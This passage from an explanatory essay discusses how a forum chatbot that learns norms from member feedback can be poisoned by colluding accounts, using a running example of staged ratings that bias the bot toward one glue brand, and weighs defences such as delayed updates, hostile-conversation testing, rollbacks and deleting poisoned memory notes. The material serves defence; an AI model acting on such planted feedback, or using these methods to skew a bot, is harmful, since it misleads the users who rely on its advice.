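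Local learning limits the damage from an attack but makes the attack easier. If a forum has 200 sincere readers and 1 per cent of them rate, the bot gets two honest ratings, and three colluders are enough to supply 60 per cent of the total. Leibo and colleagues also suggest that a supplier might improve the general model through federated learning, which combines what the local copies learn without sharing their private data. An operator who wanted the full protection of separate copies would have to opt out, or let through only lessons that many forums had reached independently.

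### Delaying a new norm

A bot can learn a norm without acting on it straight away. Leibo and colleagues suggest holding a new norm back until it has passed stress tests and safety checks. Training in batches also delays the effect of feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that Meta would train the chatbot in successive large batches and not update it during conversations, so a false rating could not change its next reply.

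Testing a chatbot in hostile conversations can reveal damage that an average score hides. When Xu and colleagues trained a smaller BlenderBot on feedback, the share of its replies that the reward model rated good rose from 83.3 to 90.4 per cent, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile test conversations fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Additional training on how to respond safely raised the share of safe replies in those conversations to 99.6 per cent and left the share rated good at 90.4 per cent.

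The tests still have to cover whatever the attacker changed. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* left general knowledge almost intact, and a standard safety test would not detect that a woodworking bot had become too favourable to one brand of glue. An operator could compare the new version's replies with the old one's on the subjects where feedback had changed most, and have a few trusted members review the differences.

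Waiting also gives sincere users time to respond. If the 15 colluders each rate the glue advice once and ten honest ratings arrive every week, the colluders' share of the ratings falls from 60 per cent after one week to 13 per cent after ten. If the colluders rate it again every week, their share stays at 60 per cent however long the operator waits. Waiting also makes the bot slower to adapt to real changes. If members decided to stop teasing each other about a recent accident, a bot with a ten-week delay would keep making the jokes for most of a season.

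### Undoing the damage

Any of these defences can fail, so the operator should keep earlier versions of the bot. OpenAI quickly restored the previous GPT-4o after a faulty update, but that fault was obvious. A bias towards one brand of glue might go unnoticed for months, and restoring a version from before the attack would also erase everything the bot had since learned from honest members. To remove only the false lessons, the operator would have to know which account had supplied each piece of feedback and retrain the old version without the colluders' feedback. That means keeping records of who praised and rebuked whom, which members may reasonably dislike.

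Deleting saved notes is simpler, but copies of them can spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a deletion has to reach every copy derived from the original, across every agent that has read it, and that researchers rarely test whether it does. If software had summarised ten rebukes in one note and three were staged, it would have to rewrite the note from the other seven.

Restoring the bot also does not undo any effect the manipulation had on the forum's members. Those who saw the staged rebukes, or read months of answers that never mentioned the glue's faults, may have stopped complaining about the glue. The restored bot would keep learning from them, and could pick up the false norm again from people who now sincerely follow it.
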